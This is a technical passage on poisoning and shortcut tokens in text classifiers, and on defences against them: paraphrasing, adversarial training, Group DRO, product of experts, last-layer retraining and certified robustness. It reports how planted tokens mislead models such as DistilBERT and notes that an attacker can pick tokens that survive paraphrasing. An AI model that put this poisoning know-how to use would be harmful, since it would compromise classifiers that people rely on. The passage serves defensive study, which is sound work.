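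Mateos Salles's 2026 thesis helps reconcile the two. In one experiment, every film review in one class contained a planted token, and two language models paraphrased the reviews. The table shows the share of planted tokens that survived.

| Planted token | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Country name | 18.7% | 20.9% |
| Colour | 15.9% | 5.7% |
| Date | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| Exclamation mark | 9.9% | 4.9% |
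| Markup | 6.7% | 3.1% |

Some tokens survived because the paraphraser worked them into the sentence. When the word "Aquamarine" followed a review that called a film silly and tedious, the paraphrase became a complaint about a film named Aquamarine. In another review, the paraphraser dropped the planted date.

In a separate experiment with names, far more tokens survived. The three models that paraphrased properly kept "Shakespeare" in 61% to 82% of film reviews. The type of token can't be the only reason for the difference, because Qwen2 7B kept "Tokyo" in about 65% of reviews but country names in only 21%, and these are similar kinds of word. The set-up of the two experiments probably mattered too.

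Grammar correction removed even less. Across three methods, 70% to 95% of the planted names and amounts remained. These programs correct errors and otherwise keep the words, and a stray name is often not an error.

In the first experiment, adding the planted token misled DistilBERT on 50.1% of test reviews without paraphrasing and 18.8% with paraphrasing. Some of that 18.8% may be ordinary error, if the measure counts every wrong prediction and not just those caused by the token. DistilBERT got 20% to 24% of unaltered reviews wrong. The rate of misled predictions also hardly varied between types of token, although country names survived paraphrasing far more often than markup did.

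In cases where a filter left at least 75% of the shortcut tokens in place, adding the other class's token changed 62% to 85% of predictions. Mateos Salles cites this experiment to conclude that even a few surviving tokens are enough to compromise a classifier, but it included no cases where only a few, such as 5%, remained.

The workshop paper's term for paraphrasing, "partial defense", is therefore fair. Paraphrasing removes most leftover markup and stray punctuation, the artefacts that tend to arise by accident. An attacker who expects paraphrasing can plant a name instead. Developers who paraphrase their data should use the same model for all classes, because rewriting only one class would give it a recognisable style.

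### Training on attacked texts

Adversarial training puts attacked texts into the training data with their correct labels. In its ideal form, it minimises the average over all training texts of

max over x′ in A(x) of loss(x′, y),

where y is the correct label of text x and A(x) is the set of edits that an attacker could make to it. Finding the worst edit for every text at every step is slow. Formento and colleagues used a cheaper version in which they attacked the training reviews, enlarged the dataset by 20% with the results, and trained for four passes through the data.

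The repair prevented few of the errors under attack. BERT's accuracy rose from 29.4% to 36.8% with hyphens and from 17.0% to 23.4% with apostrophes, while the LSTM gained only 2.4 and 1.6 points. Accuracy on unattacked reviews changed by no more than 0.2 points.

One likely reason is that words can break in many places. Each break produces different tokens, and the extra examples cover only a small share of them. A row of tildes has far fewer variants to cover. In 2021, Formento and colleagues introduced a symbol-specific form of adversarial training to reduce the influence of their special symbols. Showing a classifier the same symbol with both labels should weaken any link it has learned between the symbol and one label, much as balancing does.

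### Training against a known shortcut

Other methods change how much each training text counts. *Group DRO*, short for distributionally robust optimisation, sorts the texts into groups, such as the four combinations of label and bar. It then looks for the weights θ that minimise

max over g of L_g(θ),

where L_g is the average loss in group g. In practice, the algorithm gives each group a weight q_g. At every step it multiplies q_g by e^(ηL_g), where η is a step size, rescales the weights so that they add up to 1, and trains on the weighted loss. Suppose two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.2 and 1.7. With η at 1, far larger than usual, the second group would have 82% of the weight after one step. If that group contains only a handful of texts, however, the classifier can reduce its loss by memorising them.

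*Product of experts* adds a small second model that sees only the suspected shortcuts. During training, the two models' probabilities for each label c are multiplied and rescaled:

p(c) ∝ p_main(c) × p_shortcut(c).

The loss depends on this product, but developers use only the main model after training. Suppose the small model gives every review with a bar a 95% probability of being positive, and the main model is still at 50%. For a positive review with a bar, the product is 95%, so the error is 0.05 instead of the 0.5 it would be without the small model, and the main model learns very little from that review. For a negative review with a bar, the error is 0.95, so the main model learns a lot. The method makes deliberate use of gradient starvation, because the small model already predicts the label from the bar and the main model therefore gets little gradient for learning the shortcut.

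*Last-layer retraining* freezes the rest of the network, as switching off attention heads also does, and fits a new output layer W to balanced data. It minimises

Σ −log softmax(W**h**)_y + λ‖W‖²,

where **h** is the frozen vector for a text, y is its correct label and λ is a penalty on large weights. Ravuru and Srivastava build the balanced data from UNMASK's rules. For each rule, they combine the presence or absence of the pattern with each label and cut all the groups to the same size. With only 8 negative reviews that contain the rare symbol, this would leave 32 texts. Inserting the symbol into more reviews would help here too.

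### Different winners on different tasks

Ravuru and Srivastava compared several of these methods, though not Group DRO, on two tasks. For inference, they used HANS, a set of sentence pairs with heavy word overlap where only half the premises entail their hypotheses, so guessing scores 50%. For toxicity, they measured accuracy on the lowest-scoring of 16 groups in CivilComments. The table shows averages over three training runs of BERT.

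| Training method | HANS | CivilComments, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 52.4% | 59.0% |
| Product of experts | 63.8% | 66.0% |
| Product of experts with extra weight for rare groups | 65.0% | 64.7% |
| Last-layer retraining | No gain | 71.8% |

The method with the largest gain on HANS, 12.6 points, had the lowest CivilComments score of all the repairs tested. Last-layer retraining gained 12.9 points on CivilComments but was no better than ordinary fine-tuning on natural language inference. Ravuru and Srivastava suggest that a frozen network can't give new weights to syntactic patterns spread across three labels. For toxicity, the frozen vectors presumably already distinguish insults from mentions of a religion, so a new output layer is enough to use that difference.

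The best repairs lowered ordinary accuracy only slightly. The two product-of-experts methods changed it by at most 1.2 points on MultiNLI, and last-layer retraining lowered average accuracy on CivilComments from 92.6% to 91.0%. LEACE, which erases the shortcut's directions from the model's vectors, lowered BERT's accuracy on MultiNLI by about 15 points. The gains also depend on the model. RoBERTa, which started at 74.5% on HANS, gained only 4.1 points.

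Finding the right features mattered about as much as the choice of method. When the groups for last-layer retraining came from the ten words with the highest PMI, worst-group accuracy averaged only 64.8%. All ten words were insults, so the groups did not balance mentions of religion or race.

A change in worst-group accuracy can also hide a trade-off. With product of experts, UNMASK's features gave higher accuracy than the PMI words on harmless comments about all eight identity groups, but lower accuracy on toxic ones. Someone running a toxicity filter would have to decide whether it is worse to flag a harmless comment or miss a toxic one.

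These tests all involve common patterns, such as shared words and mentions of identity, so they provide little evidence about how well the methods remove a symbol that occurs in 48 texts.

### Guarantees against a few edits

Certified robustness is a proof that no edit up to a certain size can change the label of a given text. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, obtain one by limiting how far a single character edit can move the gap between two logits. If the gap is g and each edit moves it by at most G, the label is safe against

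k = ⌊g / G⌋

edits, where the brackets mean rounding down. With a gap of 1.5 and a limit of 0.6 per edit, k is 2. Insertions, deletions and replacements all count.

They trained small convolutional networks so that G stays at or below 1. On AG News, the best network labelled 74.8% of unaltered texts correctly. For 38.8% of texts, its label was correct and certified against any single edit, and for 13.9%, against any two edits. The proof misses some texts that are safe. Testing every possible single edit showed that 62.1% were safe, but this took 29 seconds per text instead of a hundredth of a second.

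The constraint reduced accuracy on short film reviews from between 86% and 89% to between 63% and 67%. It also doesn't cover transformers, because their tokenisers merge characters and their attention layers have no fixed limit on how much a small change in input can alter the output.

Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, use a method that can be applied to transformers. The program makes many copies of a text, deletes tokens from each at random, classifies the copies and takes the most common label. Suppose it deletes each token with probability ψ, and a writer adds r tokens. All the added tokens disappear from a copy with probability ψ^r, and that copy is then just like a copy of the original. If a share μ of the original's copies got the correct label, at least

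ψ^r × μ

of the altered text's copies will too. With two labels, the prediction is safe while this stays above one half.

With ψ at 0.9 and μ at 0.98, the guarantee covers six added tokens. For fifty tildes, the lower limit is half a percent, too low to guarantee anything. Covering all fifty would require deleting about 98.7% of tokens, leaving fewer than three from a 200-token review. The classifier might still withstand the tildes without a guarantee.

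Huang and colleagues improve on a fixed deletion rate by deleting more from longer texts, which usually tolerate it. For the median text, this increased the number of altered versions covered by the certificate by up to 30 orders of magnitude. Only about five more edits would account for that increase, because with a vocabulary of 30,000 there are about three million ways to add one token to a 100-token text. Each edit changes a token, not a character, so the apostrophe in "withou't" uses up at least four edits by replacing one token with at least four.

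Certificates also differ in which edits they cover. The one in *CluCERT* (2025) counts only replaced tokens, so it doesn't apply to added filler. In *CERT-ED*, replacements are the worst case and set the limit for insertions and deletions too. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) derives a separate certificate for a fixed number of insertions. Against fifty tildes, a cleaning rule that reduces a run of identical symbols to one would be more useful than any of these, but it wouldn't shorten a string that alternates tildes with another symbol.

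### Judging a repair

Repairing a classifier produces a new one, so the old test results no longer apply. The auditor should repeat the removal and insertion tests for the bar, then rerun the automatic search on the complete system. This should include any cleaning step, because an attacker's text passes through it too and the search may find an edit that survives it.

Removing one shortcut can strengthen another. Suppose an export script left both a bar and a double space in the same positive reviews. Because of gradient starvation, the classifier learns little about the double space until developers delete the bars and retrain it. The invented figures below show what the tests might find. Each deletion is made both in the training reviews and in the reviews the classifier labels in use.

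| Accuracy (invented data) | Before repair | Bars deleted | Bars and double spaces deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out reviews | 90.05% | 90.04% | 90.00% |
| Negative reviews, bar added | 0% | 90% | 90% |
| Negative reviews, double space added | 81% | 35% | 90% |

A developer who retested only the bar would stop at the middle column, with a classifier that is still easy to fool.

One training run is not enough to judge a repair. The best HANS score in the UNMASK comparison had a standard deviation of 4.4 points over three runs. A repair can also pass a test by ruining the classifier. For example, padding stopped affecting the predictions of five GPT-2 models because they gave every text the same label.

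The results should include accuracy on clean texts for each label, the results under attack, and the share of legitimate texts that any filter rejects. For last-layer retraining on CivilComments, the small loss in average accuracy may well be worth accepting if people try to evade the toxicity filter. A similar loss would not be worth accepting for an archive of old reviews.
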